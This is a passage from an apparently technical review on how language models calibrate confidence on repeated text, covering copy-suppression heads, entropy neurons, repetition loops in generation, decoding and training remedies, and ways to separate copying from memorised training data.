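In the fully trained 160M model, one head lowers the repeated name's logit more than any other. At step 2,000, that head put less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention and lowered the name's logit by only 0.03. By step 3,000, it put 85% of its attention there and lowered the logit by 1.3. By the end of training, those figures had reached 93% and 6.2.

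Dahiya and Blondin then copied the mature head's weights into the same head of the early model and changed nothing else. To measure the effect, they subtracted the repeated name's logit from the correct name's and calculated how far the transplant moved this difference towards its final value.

| Model | Share of the total improvement recovered | Forced-choice accuracy after the transplant |
|---|---|---|
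| Pythia 160M | 35% | 69% |
| Pythia 410M | 68% | 89% |
| Pythia 1B | 41% | 81% |

So a single head is enough to reverse the early preference on most prompts, though the remaining improvement must come from elsewhere. Two separately trained GPT-2 models showed the same order of development. In OLMo-1B, a model from another family, information about the second mention was harmful early in training and helpful later, but the researchers didn't identify the heads responsible.

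The early failure was more a ranking error than a case of overconfidence. At its worst point, Pythia 160M gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and a model that gives a wrong name a probability of 2.4% may still be well calibrated.

The Pythia head may also do something different from L10H7. In the same kind of sentence, L10H7 attends to the correct name, because other heads in GPT-2 are promoting it, and lowers its logit, though not enough to change the answer. The Pythia head lowers the logit of the wrong name. Both heads could be suppressing whatever earlier layers have promoted, but the Pythia head could instead be suppressing a name because it has occurred twice, whether or not anything has promoted it.

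### Learned calibration or a by-product

Training may have produced these components because they correct the model's confidence in copying. Or they may have formed for another reason and improved calibration as a side effect.

Entropy neurons are hard to explain without calibration, because they do little besides change confidence. They also tend to have unusually large weights in GPT-2, even though training penalises large weights, so they must reduce the loss enough to offset that penalty. The unused space they write to may have an unrelated origin. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M and found more of this space in the one trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout may have created the space, and the neurons then used it.

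The case for the overconfidence theory is weaker for suppressing heads. The theory concerns predictions so close to certainty that raising them further gains almost nothing. In Pythia 160M, suppression began to develop when the model gave the repeated name a probability of only a few percent in the naming task, so removing bad copies is a better explanation at that stage than restraining near-certain ones. Those figures come from one kind of sentence, though, and the head might have had more confident mistakes to correct in other text.

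Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may only become useful once there is something to suppress, or the order may reflect the training data. They suggest changing how copying develops during training and seeing how suppression changes. McDougall and colleagues proposed a complementary test: examine a suppressing head just as it forms and check whether the wrong predictions it corrects were near-certain.

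The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Suppose a model gives a copied word a probability of 0.5 in contexts where that word is right 10% of the time. A head that lowers the probability to 0.1 both removes a bad copy and corrects overconfidence, and the loss falls by the same amount under either description. There may then be no definite answer about which of the two the head was for. Whether the model ends up calibrated on repeated text can still be measured with two reliability diagrams for text that matches an earlier passage, one with the head active and one without.

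### Evidence from larger models

Copy suppression is harder to isolate in larger models. In GPT-2 Medium, McDougall and colleagues found two heads with attention patterns like L10H7's. In a later post, they report finding no example as clean as L10H7 in larger models, although they still found heads in Llama models whose weights tend to lower the logits of the tokens they attend to. Suppression may be spread across many heads. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined how models list several answers to one question and found that most attention heads contributed to both promoting and suppressing tokens.

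Suppression in other models also seems indiscriminate. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) studied heads that help a model give the true answer when the prompt contains a false one, as in the altered sentence about the iPhone. Strengthening those heads could also inhibit correct facts, which suggests they suppress copied tokens in general. Increasing suppression would therefore be a poor way to fix overconfident copying, because it would lower confidence in correct copies as well as wrong ones. The heads were more specialised by subject in larger models.

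Entropy neurons are easier to find in larger models. In Llama 2 7B, as in GPT-2 Small, they were among the last-layer neurons whose activity changed most on repeated text. Ablating the strongest one lowered entropy, which increased the loss on wrong predictions and reduced it on right ones. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) identified entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B too, but they had smaller weights than other neurons, so a search that relies on large weights could miss them.

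Chat-tuned models are often more confident than the base models they come from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared entropy neurons before and after this tuning and found largely the same neurons with very similar properties, so these neurons can't explain the change in confidence. But the comparison considered only the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights, so it would have missed any entropy neurons like those in Llama-3-8B.

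## When the repeated text was written by the model itself

In the tests described so far, a person or a program put both copies of the repeated text into the input. When a model generates text, it adds each token to the input before predicting the next, so its own output makes up more and more of the input. The model processes its own repeats in the same way as repeats in a human document, but the two are not equally good evidence.

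### What a model's own output is worth

Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to a company having been founded in 1912. If it then reads "1912" in a document by someone else, it should become more confident, because the author probably knew the date or looked it up. If the model wrote "1912" itself by sampling from its own probabilities, it has no new information, so the date is still only 30% likely to be right. Training gives a model little reason to make this distinction, because the text it learns from comes from other sources and usually carries new information.

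Whether the model is overconfident depends on what we take its probability to mean. Documents rarely contradict themselves about dates, so if the founding year comes up again, a probability of 0.99 for "1912" may be well calibrated as a prediction of the text. But 0.99 would be far too high as the probability that the company was founded in 1912.

If a model's probabilities matched human writing exactly and a program drew every token from them, the finished texts would contain repeats exactly as often as human texts do, so the model's own output wouldn't mislead its predictions. The output can mislead them when the probabilities are wrong or when the program chooses tokens in some other way. Greedy decoding, for example, always takes the most likely token. Other programs lower the temperature, a number that divides every logit before softmax, or use top-p sampling, which draws only from the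 most likely tokens that together make up a share p of the probability.

In experiments on long chains of simple steps, errors in a model's own history led to more errors, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls "self-conditioning". Gemma 3 12B performed much better when it saw only its most recent turns, though a shorter input may also help for other reasons. Asking models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises this research, reports that the effect didn't depend on model size in Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering. A model's own output can also help it, for example when it writes down an intermediate result.

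### How confidence grows with each repeat

Self-reinforcement is the rise in a sentence's predicted probability each time it is repeated in the input. Xu and colleagues measure it with the average token probability after n earlier occurrences:

TP(n) = (1/L) Σ p(x(l) | n copies of the sentence, then x(1) … x(l−1))

Here x(l) is token l of a sentence with L tokens. The sum runs over all L tokens, and the researchers average the result over many sentences. TP(0) is the average for the first occurrence.

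When Xu and colleagues repeated sentences up to 100 times, TP rose almost steadily with n and then levelled off. It rose faster and higher for sentences that were already likely before any repetition, and less for random sequences. Yan and colleagues found that ten repeats raised the probability of even random sequences close to 1 in models with up to 65 billion parameters. They suggest that their models' larger size and training data may explain the difference.

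Yan and colleagues also repeated random sentences while replacing most of the tokens with new random ones each time. Keeping a single token unchanged was enough to start the effect, raising that token's probability. When they kept two adjacent tokens, the probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When the two tokens were further apart, it rose to only about 0.2, regardless of the distance.

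Growing confidence over an unbroken run of copies can be justified, as with the file compressors' estimators. Yan and colleagues also counted words in Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a stretch of 1,024 tokens, the more likely it was to appear again. Part of this trend may arise because common words reach high counts more often. Sentences rarely repeat back to back in Wikipedia, but that doesn't count against growing confidence, because it doesn't show how likely a text that has already repeated a sentence ten times is to repeat it again. Song lyrics and computer logs with that many repeats often continue them.

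TP also gives little information about the point where a human writer would be most likely to stop repeating. Most tokens in a repeated sentence only complete a sentence already under way. The first token of each new copy, where the text could turn to something else, counts no more than the others.

### From the first repeat to lock-in

One of Xu and colleagues' examples begins with a human-written passage about a lunar crater. Their model continued it by greedy decoding, wrote a sentence about the location of the South Crater, and then wrote the same sentence over and over. Their account of such loops goes roughly as follows:

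1. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token each time, so it tends to produce sentences with a high initial probability, which are also the ones that reinforce themselves most.
2. When the sentence ends, its own opening words are again the most likely continuation. Once they are in place, the earlier copy raises the probability of the rest.
3. Every further copy raises the probability again. Greedy decoding can leave the loop only if another token becomes the most likely one.

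With greedy decoding, a loop can continue even if the model gives each repeated token a probability of only 0.4, as long as every other token has a lower probability. With sampling, the length of the loop depends heavily on the exact probability. If a sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each one 0.99, it will complete another copy 82% of the time and produce about 4.5 more copies on average before it departs from the sentence. At 0.9999 per token, the average is about 500 copies.

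Most of the repetition in greedy text seems to come from always choosing the most likely token. In greedy text from Xu and colleagues' model, 44% of four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 1.1% in human text. With top-p sampling (p = 0.9) from the same model, the figure was 1.4%. The loops in greedy text are therefore not good evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

A model can be calibrated at the point where it enters a loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained small transformers on walks through a graph. Each walk went from a start node to a junction with five paths, one of which led to the goal. At the junction, the training walks took the right path 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't distinguish the right path from the others should give each path 14% and the return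 30%. That 30% is calibrated because it matches the training walks, but it is also the highest probability, so greedy decoding will always return to the start. The transformers did loop, and greedy decoding reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, although picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

Pipis and colleagues then changed the training data so that one walk in a thousand only went back and forth between the start and the junction. Once a loop had begun, the model's probability of returning to the start climbed towards 1, whereas it had stayed roughly constant without those walks.

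Bayes' rule gives the same pattern. An ordinary walk makes the round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping walk makes it with certainty, so each trip multiplies the odds of a looping walk by nearly five. The odds start at 1 to 999 and reach about 2.5 to 1 after five trips, when the chance of another return is 80%. After seven trips, that chance is 99%. These predictions would be right for a walk from the training data. But under greedy decoding, the program took every return because it was the top choice, not because the walk was a looping one. The trips are therefore no evidence of a looping walk, though the model's prediction changes as if they were.

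Some loops don't depend on this feedback. In another version of the task, the training walks took one of the five paths at random on each visit to the junction. Under greedy decoding, the model's top choice was the same on consecutive visits 80% of the time, which could be because the model had just taken that path. Its second choice also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though the model never took it. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the model's small errors persist from one visit to the next by themselves.

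Larger models loop too. Pipis and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length, on problems from a school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its responses, while the 32-billion-parameter model whose outputs it was trained on looped in 4%. If the smaller model had learned those outputs perfectly, it wouldn't have looped so much more, so errors in learning must be part of the cause.

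For *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues built 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. Among models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the tasks when reasoning at length, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 62%. In the loops the researchers examined closely, entropy dropped towards zero as soon as the verbatim repetition began. When whole statements repeated, the model had usually restated the same ideas in different words first, so a measure based on exact matches would miss the start of the problem.

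### The same loop from different prompts

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that arise on their own with loops that an experimenter sets up. They gave Pythia 1.4B, a model from 2023, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue greedily. It ended up in a loop 82% of the time. For each loop, they wrote a second prompt consisting of two copies of the looping passage. Both prompts led to the same repeated text.

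In the natural loops, the model was confident from the early cycles on. With the copied passages, its confidence started much lower and rose sharply around the second cycle. Later, it became nearly certain in both cases. The design explains some of the early gap. Mahaut and Franzon selected the natural passages because greedy decoding had produced them, so every token was the model's top choice in its original context, which the second prompt left out.

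The attention heads are better evidence that the mechanisms differ. Two heads promoted the next token of the loop in both conditions, while others did so in only one. Most heads contributed a little to the loop with natural prompts, whereas a few heads made most of the contribution with copied passages. With copied passages, some heads also increasingly promoted tokens that would end the loop, much as the suppressing heads in GPT-2 counteract copying.

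The two kinds of loop also behaved differently under top-p sampling. After several cycles, loops from copied passages continued almost word for word even at high values of p, while natural loops often kept repeating but with changes to the text. The differences were smaller in the 70-million-parameter Pythia. A model's near certainty late in a loop therefore doesn't reliably show how the loop began, and results from pasted-in repeats may not apply to repeats the model generates itself.

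### Entropy over long generations

If self-reinforcement dominated generated text, models would become more certain the longer they wrote. On average, base models become less certain. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared a model's entropy on its own text with its loss on human text:

entropy calibration error = average entropy per token on generated text − average loss per token on human text

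The earlier comparison of loss with entropy used human text for both. Here the model generates the text on which its entropy is measured, so errors can build up. If the entropy is higher than the loss, the model's text is too unpredictable and tends to be incoherent, and if it is lower, the text is too predictable and tends to be repetitive.

Cao and colleagues tested four families of base models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and computer code. With ordinary sampling, the error was positive and grew as the text got longer. They suggest that models sometimes draw a token that was rare in their training data, which disrupts later predictions.

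Larger models were hardly better on prose. The researchers describe the error as proportional to model size raised to a power, which averaged about −0.05 for the two prose collections. Even with a power of −0.1, reducing the error to a tenth would take a model ten billion times larger. For code, the power was about −0.3, so a model roughly 2,000 times larger would be enough. They explain that prose contains more rare words and ideas, so larger training sets keep adding new rare cases.

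These results contradict the idea that base models generally become overconfident as they read more of their own output, but they don't rule out overconfidence in loops. Cao and colleagues averaged over 5,000 texts, and a few loops with almost no entropy could disappear in an average entropy that is too high overall. Their main measurements also use ordinary sampling, which rarely starts loops.

Lowering the temperature reduced entropy and could bring the calibration error to zero, but it also raised the loss on human text. Average entropy and average loss can match even though the individual predictions have become worse. Tuning models to follow instructions had a similar effect, and in the largest tuned models, entropy was too low.

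### Answers marked as the model's own

Chat models show a different kind of overconfidence in their own output, one that doesn't require repetition. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared either in the user's message or as the model's own reply. Six open models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

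In this test, the researchers inserted every option in turn, so the models hadn't chosen the answers presented as theirs. A model's real answers are right more often than options picked at random, so some extra confidence in an answer that appears to be its own could be reasonable. But that can't justify the whole effect. The four options exclude one another, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message. The bias also appeared in tests without answer options, such as mathematical word problems, and calibration was worse there too.

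This bias differs from self-reinforcement, which occurs in base models and affects the probability that a text will continue as before. The bias affects the probability that a model assigns to an answer being true, and it depends on who appears to have written the text. A chat model could have either problem without the other. Both are reasons not to treat a model's agreement with its earlier output as independent confirmation.

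### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedies change how a program picks tokens without changing the model's probabilities. A higher temperature makes loops rarer, but Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap. In one version of their graph task, sampling at a temperature of 1 mostly broke the loops, but the walks were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's because the model assigned too little probability to the right path.

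*Penalty Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and Wang, 2023) keeps greedy decoding but divides the logit of every token that appeared in the last 100 positions by 1.5. If a copied token has a logit of 15.4 and 49,999 others have logits of 0, the penalty lowers its logit to 10.3 and its probability from 0.99 to 0.37. Greedy decoding will still choose it unless a token that wasn't used recently has a logit above 10.3.

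The penalty also applies to necessary repeats, such as names and the word "the". Zhu and colleagues warn that penalties can make the text drift off topic or end too early, and they added the 100-token limit and a separate length adjustment to reduce these problems. The penalty also doesn't produce better probability estimates. Its size depends partly on an arbitrary zero point, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but changes the effect of dividing some logits by 1.5.

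In tests with GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, tokens that recurred with a higher probability than before made up 44% of greedy text but only 5% of text written with the penalty. This measure divides by all tokens in the text, so it falls whenever fewer tokens recur, and the drop doesn't show that the penalty made the model less prone to self-reinforcement. Given a repeated sentence, GPT-2 XL's own probabilities would rise just as before.

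DITTO, the training method that Xu and colleagues propose, does change those probabilities. It fine-tunes a model on ordinary text mixed with artificial texts that repeat a single sentence. On the artificial texts, the loss for each token is

−log(1 − |p(n) − λ p(n−1)|)

where p(n) is the token's probability after n earlier copies. The loss is lowest when each probability is λ times the previous one. With λ = 0.5, the setting for open-ended writing, a probability of 0.8 should fall to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. After training, the probabilities did fall rapidly with each repeat. In greedy text, the share of repeated sentences dropped from 14.5% to 2.9%, and perplexity on human-written Wikipedia text improved from 25.7 to 24.3.

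The lower perplexity means that DITTO improved the model's predictions on average, which can include better calibration. But it trains the model to lower its probabilities at a fixed rate with each repeat, whether or not real texts behave that way. If a song repeats its chorus a fourth time, a model that gives the next word a probability of 0.1 is badly underconfident. Whole-sentence repeats are so rare in Wikipedia that such errors would hardly affect the perplexity. Xu and colleagues didn't publish a reliability diagram for repeated text, so we don't know whether DITTO corrected overconfidence there or replaced it with underconfidence.

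Repetition does more harm in generated proteins, where it can prevent the chain from folding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models*, reduced it by steering, or adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it generates. To find the vector, they collected repetitive and varied proteins with similar predicted folding quality, then subtracted the repetitive group's average internal state from the varied group's. With the protein model ProtGPT2, steering raised a diversity score from 0.73 to 0.82–0.85 and a predicted-folding score from 0.62 to 0.70–0.72, depending on which collection of natural proteins they used. A repetition penalty raised diversity to 0.78 and left the folding score unchanged. The folding scores come from the structure-prediction program AlphaFold, not from laboratory tests.

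Steering changes the model's probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure calibration. Many natural proteins contain repeats, and a model steered away from repetition might be underconfident about those repeats.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues improved the calibration of a model's confidence in whole answers by moving its answer into the user's message before asking how likely it was to be correct. In their main test, this lowered the ECE by 10 to 26 percentage points on average. The method requires no retraining, but it changes only the model's later judgement of the answer, not the probabilities with which it wrote the answer.

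Cao and colleagues prove that it is possible in principle to correct the entropy of generated text without raising the loss on human text. Their procedure adjusts each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be if the model chose it. Two equally likely tokens could then get different corrections if one would lead into a near-certain loop and the other into incoherent text. But the procedure needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step, and they consider it impractical.

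## Telling copying from the prompt apart from memorised training text

A model may complete a passage with near certainty because the passage appears earlier in the prompt, because it was in the training data, or both. The model has nothing to copy the first time a passage appears in a prompt, so comparing its confidence on the first and second appearances, for passages inside and outside the training data, can often separate the two explanations.

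### The two-by-two test

Take one set of passages that the model trained on and a comparable set that it didn't. Put two copies of each passage in a prompt and record the average loss on each copy. The four averages reflect different sources of confidence:

| | First showing in the prompt | Second showing |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the training data | Plain predictability | Copying and predictability |
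| In the training data | Memorisation and predictability | Copying, memorisation and predictability |

If a model is confident the first time a training passage appears in the prompt, it has memorised the passage or the text is predictable enough for any good model to guess, such as a run of consecutive numbers or a standard copyright notice. The model's confidence on the first appearance of comparable passages it was not trained on indicates how much predictability contributes. If the model becomes confident only when the passage appears a second time, it is probably copying from the prompt.

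Here is an example with invented losses, in nats per token:

| | First showing | Second showing |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the training data | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| In the training data | 0.5 | 0.05 |

If the two sets are equally hard, memorisation lowers the loss on the first showing by 2.5 nats. Copying lowers the loss on the unseen passages by 2.9 nats. The model typically gives the right token a probability of 0.05 on the first showing of an unseen passage, 0.61 on the first showing of a training passage, and at least 0.90 on the second showing of either.

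For the training passages, the second showing lowers the loss by only 0.45 nats, but there were only 0.5 nats left to remove, so the small drop doesn't mean that the model copies less from text it has memorised. The loss in the bottom right cell can't show whether the model copied from the prompt or recalled its training text. Changing a detail in the prompt's first copy can help tell the two apart. If a memorised biography gives someone's birthplace as Phoenix and the first copy has Denver instead, predicting "Denver" in the second copy suggests copying, while predicting "Phoenix" suggests memorisation.

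Models also recall memorised text better after reading more of it. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, a model with 6 billion parameters exactly completed 33% of a set of training sequences after reading 50 tokens of each, and 65% after reading 450. A memorised passage can therefore become predictable in the second copy only because the model has read more of it. A fair comparison needs an equally long stretch of the original document before the first copy.

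### Choosing comparable passages

Subtracting 0.5 from 3.0 measures memorisation only if both sets would be equally hard for a model that had trained on neither. Often they aren't, because much of the repeated text on websites is boilerplate. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, notes that apparent memorisation after a single exposure is often the model reconstructing a template or a frequent pattern.

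One control is to give the same prompts to a model with different training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* compared a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model trained on the Pile with a GPT-2 model of similar size that wasn't. On a set of Pile sequences weighted towards heavily duplicated ones, GPT-Neo's completions matched the original text exactly for 40% of sequences, and GPT-2's for about 6%. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, common phrases and repetitions of the same few tokens. A model can complete such repetitions by copying from the prompt, even if the passage wasn't in its training data.

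A stronger control is to decide at random which passages go into the training data. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on web text with book passages, biographies and other material inserted. They randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times, so the groups should be equally hard on average. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, so that texts assigned 0 copies would not appear in the training data. The models, data and code are public, so anyone can run the two-by-two test on them.

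von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, matched difficulty directly. They scored book excerpts with a model that had trained only on web pages and discarded those it seemed to know already. They then divided the rest into 12 groups with similar perplexity and trained 3-billion-parameter models on them, showing each group a different number of times, from 1 to 128.

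An outside researcher can rarely be sure that a passage is absent from a closed model's training data. Text written after the model's training ended is safer, though it may quote older text. Even a search of open data can miss a source, because a model can learn more than exact wording. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of biographies, the models could supply many of the personal details.

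Fresh random strings, like those in the duplication test described earlier, avoid these problems, but a long run of one repeated token is a poor substitute. Transformers typically give a large share of their attention to the first token of an input. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a long run of one token can attract the same heavy attention and disturb the model's output. If a model fails to continue such a run, that is therefore only weak evidence about copying in general.

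### Removing the copying heads

If copying explains the model's confidence on the second showing, disabling the induction heads should reduce that confidence. In the invented example, the second-showing loss on unseen passages should rise from 0.10 towards 3.0, while the first-showing loss on training passages should stay near 0.5.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports an ablation of this type. The researchers grouped attention heads using the model's weights, then disabled the group where the induction heads were concentrated. This removed nearly all of the model's advantage on the second of two identical blocks of random tokens. They also tracked the loss on ordinary text from the Pile to check for broader damage to the model. The result held in six models, from GPT-2 Small to Pythia 2.8B. In the larger models, the group could include more than half of a layer's heads,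 so the researchers also ablated other heads for comparison, matching either the group's layers or its size.

If a model copies less after part of it is disabled, that doesn't prove the disabled part did the copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the strongest induction head in small models and, separately, the block of neurons in the same layer. Disabling the neurons did at least comparable damage. In Pythia 70M, it lowered a copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. The neurons may prepare information that the copying heads need, or disabling them may disrupt the network in other ways.

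Feucht and colleagues found that models can copy English words through heads that carry whole words, even without token induction heads, which copy single tokens. So if removing the token induction heads leaves the loss low on a second showing of ordinary prose, that doesn't establish memorisation. Running the same ablation on unseen prose would show how much copying remains.

Disabling memorisation is not as simple. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models on data with chosen sequences inserted. They found that the models' recall of these sequences relied on information spread across the network and on their general language ability. Methods meant to erase the sequences often failed and also made the models worse at language. Passages the model never trained on are therefore a better way to remove memorisation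 from the comparison.

### How duplicates become memorised

Training on a token changes the weights to raise that token's logit and lower the others. The upward push on the token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so the push is 95 times larger at p = 0.05 than at p = 0.99. A single occurrence of a passage usually has only a small effect, and later training on other text can undo part of it. When the passage recurs, the changes can accumulate until p is close to 1.

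*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) measured the effect of duplicates in the training data. It prompted GPT-Neo models with the beginnings of training sequences and counted how often they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of sequences they continued exactly rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that when models generate text without such prompts, a sequence with ten copies in the training data appears about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one.

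A model that matched the training frequencies would produce the ten-copy sequence only ten times as often as the single-copy one. But small differences per token multiply over a sequence. Suppose both sequences have 50 tokens, and the model gives each token of the single-copy sequence a probability of 0.80. A thousandfold difference then requires about 0.92 per token for the duplicated sequence, while a tenfold difference would require about 0.84. So a hundredfold excess at the sequence level could come from excess confidence of about eight percentage points per token. Some of the excess may be appropriate. A sequence that occurs once is often one of many similar texts that could have been in the training data, so a good model should give some probability to the others.

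Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data reproduced memorised text one tenth as often. Later studies confirm the link between repetition and memorisation, and *FictionalQA* (2025) describes this link as the most widely corroborated result in this literature.

The controlled studies of 2025 and 2026 show that memorisation depends on more than the number of copies. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. At the same number of copies, models trained on the larger set memorised less. The timing of the copies also mattered. In their 1-billion-parameter models, texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memorisation at the end, while texts confined to the last quarter left more than texts spread throughout.

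Confidence also starts to rise before a model can reproduce a passage. For recent Wikipedia passages, four copies significantly lowered the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model, but a difference in exact reproduction appeared only at 16 copies. A test that counts only exact completions would have missed the effect of four copies.

von Arx and Dieudonné found that the form of the repeats affects how confident the model becomes. One of their models always read the books from left to right. The other read them in a fill-in-the-middle format, which presents the text before and after a gap and then the missing part. The gap was in a different place each time. After reading 100 tokens of an excerpt, the models had to predict the next 32. The researchers counted these as extractable if the model gave the whole stretch a probability of at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of about 0.81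 per token.

The left-to-right model met this threshold on 3,279 of roughly 337,000 stretches, and the fill-in-the-middle model on 2,230. But with 128 copies, the fill-in-the-middle model met it more often. It gave more stretches a moderate probability, while the left-to-right model gave more of them a very high one. So repeating a text exactly seems especially likely to produce near certainty. Memorised text can also meet the threshold without reaching the 0.99 per token that is common for text copied from the prompt.

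### When memorisation displaces copying

Training on repeated text can make a model worse at copying from its prompt. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained transformers on 100 billion tokens each, most of them unique and the rest repeats of a small subset. When repeats made up a tenth of the tokens and each repeated text appeared about 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model predicted new text about as well as a model half its size trained without repeats.

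Repeated training data harmed copying more than prediction in general. The researchers measured the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* pasted 11 times. When 3% of the training tokens were repeated the most harmful number of times, some models copied only as well as ordinary models a third of their size. On new text, the same share of repeats harmed performance at most as much as making the model 1.15 times smaller. In the worst-affected two-layer models, whose training data was half repeats, the loss didn't fall as more copies were added to the prompt.

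The *Harry Potter* paragraph is so widely quoted that it may have been in the training data, in which case a test on it would measure memorisation as well as copying. But Hernandez and colleagues also used repeated random tokens to measure how well attention heads found the earlier match. With 3% repeats, the heads performed on average like those of an ordinary model about a third smaller. The damage to induction heads was less consistent than that to copying, and it was disproportionate mainly when the share of repeats was low.

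Individual words show how this can affect confidence. The name "Potters" consists of the tokens "Pot" and "ters". On its last three appearances in the paragraph, an ordinary one-layer model gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while one trained with 10% repeats gave it less than 4%. Copying was right each time, so the second model was badly underconfident. Results for two-layer models were more mixed. The one trained on repeats did slightly better on a few names and far worse on others.

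Hernandez and colleagues explain the overall damage with a rough calculation. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one with 400 million about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its data perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss is then

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training can favour memorisation even though the model gets worse on new text. The damage should be greatest at intermediate amounts of repetition, because the model can't memorise texts that each appear only a few times, and memorising a tiny set that appears very often takes little capacity.

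This calculation explains why memorisation can compete with other abilities for capacity, but not why copying suffers most. One likely reason is that a model doesn't need to copy from a passage it has memorised. It can predict the repeated names from its weights, so its errors on them are close to zero and training does little to build heads that would look them up in the prompt. The evidence for this is indirect. In one two-layer model, a simpler head seemed to have replaced the induction head, but an analysis of each head's contributions to the logits didn't clearly identify the cause.

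Smaller experiments show the competition between copying and memorisation more directly. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to complete pairs of tokens that had appeared earlier in the input. The model could memorise a token's usual partner, but it could complete rare pairs only by looking back at the input. Circuits for the two strategies competed during training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that when the training sequences come from only a few sources, memorising those sources is faster and gives a lower loss than learning a general method, so the model only memorises.

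Repeated training text can encourage copying as well as memorisation, depending on where the copies are. If two copies of a document are in separate training inputs, the model can't look back from one to the other, so only storing the text in its weights will help. If both are in the same input, copying helps too. A second copy in the same input makes tokens recur more often and raises the reliability of one-token matches, the measure that *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* uses, while a copy in a separate input changes neither.

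*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) used this difference deliberately, copying stretches of about 64 tokens to later points in the same training input to improve a model's ability to retrieve earlier text. It mixed these repeats into ordinary text because training on copying alone had made the models worse at general prediction. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen, 2025) found that, in artificial tasks, repetition could greatly speed up the formation of attention patterns like those of induction heads. The damage that Hernandez and colleagues observed is therefore a risk of certain kinds and amounts of repetition. The inserted texts in Hubble made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, and Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability, though this doesn't rule out a small effect on copying.

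### Calibration after too much repetition

Fine-tuning often repeats each example several times, which makes every example a training duplicate. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and compared the model after three passes and after ten. Accuracy on a separate set of school mathematics problems hardly changed, from 75.6% to 76.4%, but the ECE rose from 0.145 to 0.204. After ten passes the model was overconfident, with most of its confidence scores above 0.9.

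Confidence here is the average probability of the tokens in the model's solution, which the researchers compared with how often the final answer was right. Even a model with perfectly calibrated token probabilities could have a high ECE by this measure, because one unlikely but crucial token can make a solution wrong even when the average probability is high. The increase in ECE is more informative than either value alone, because accuracy stayed about the same.

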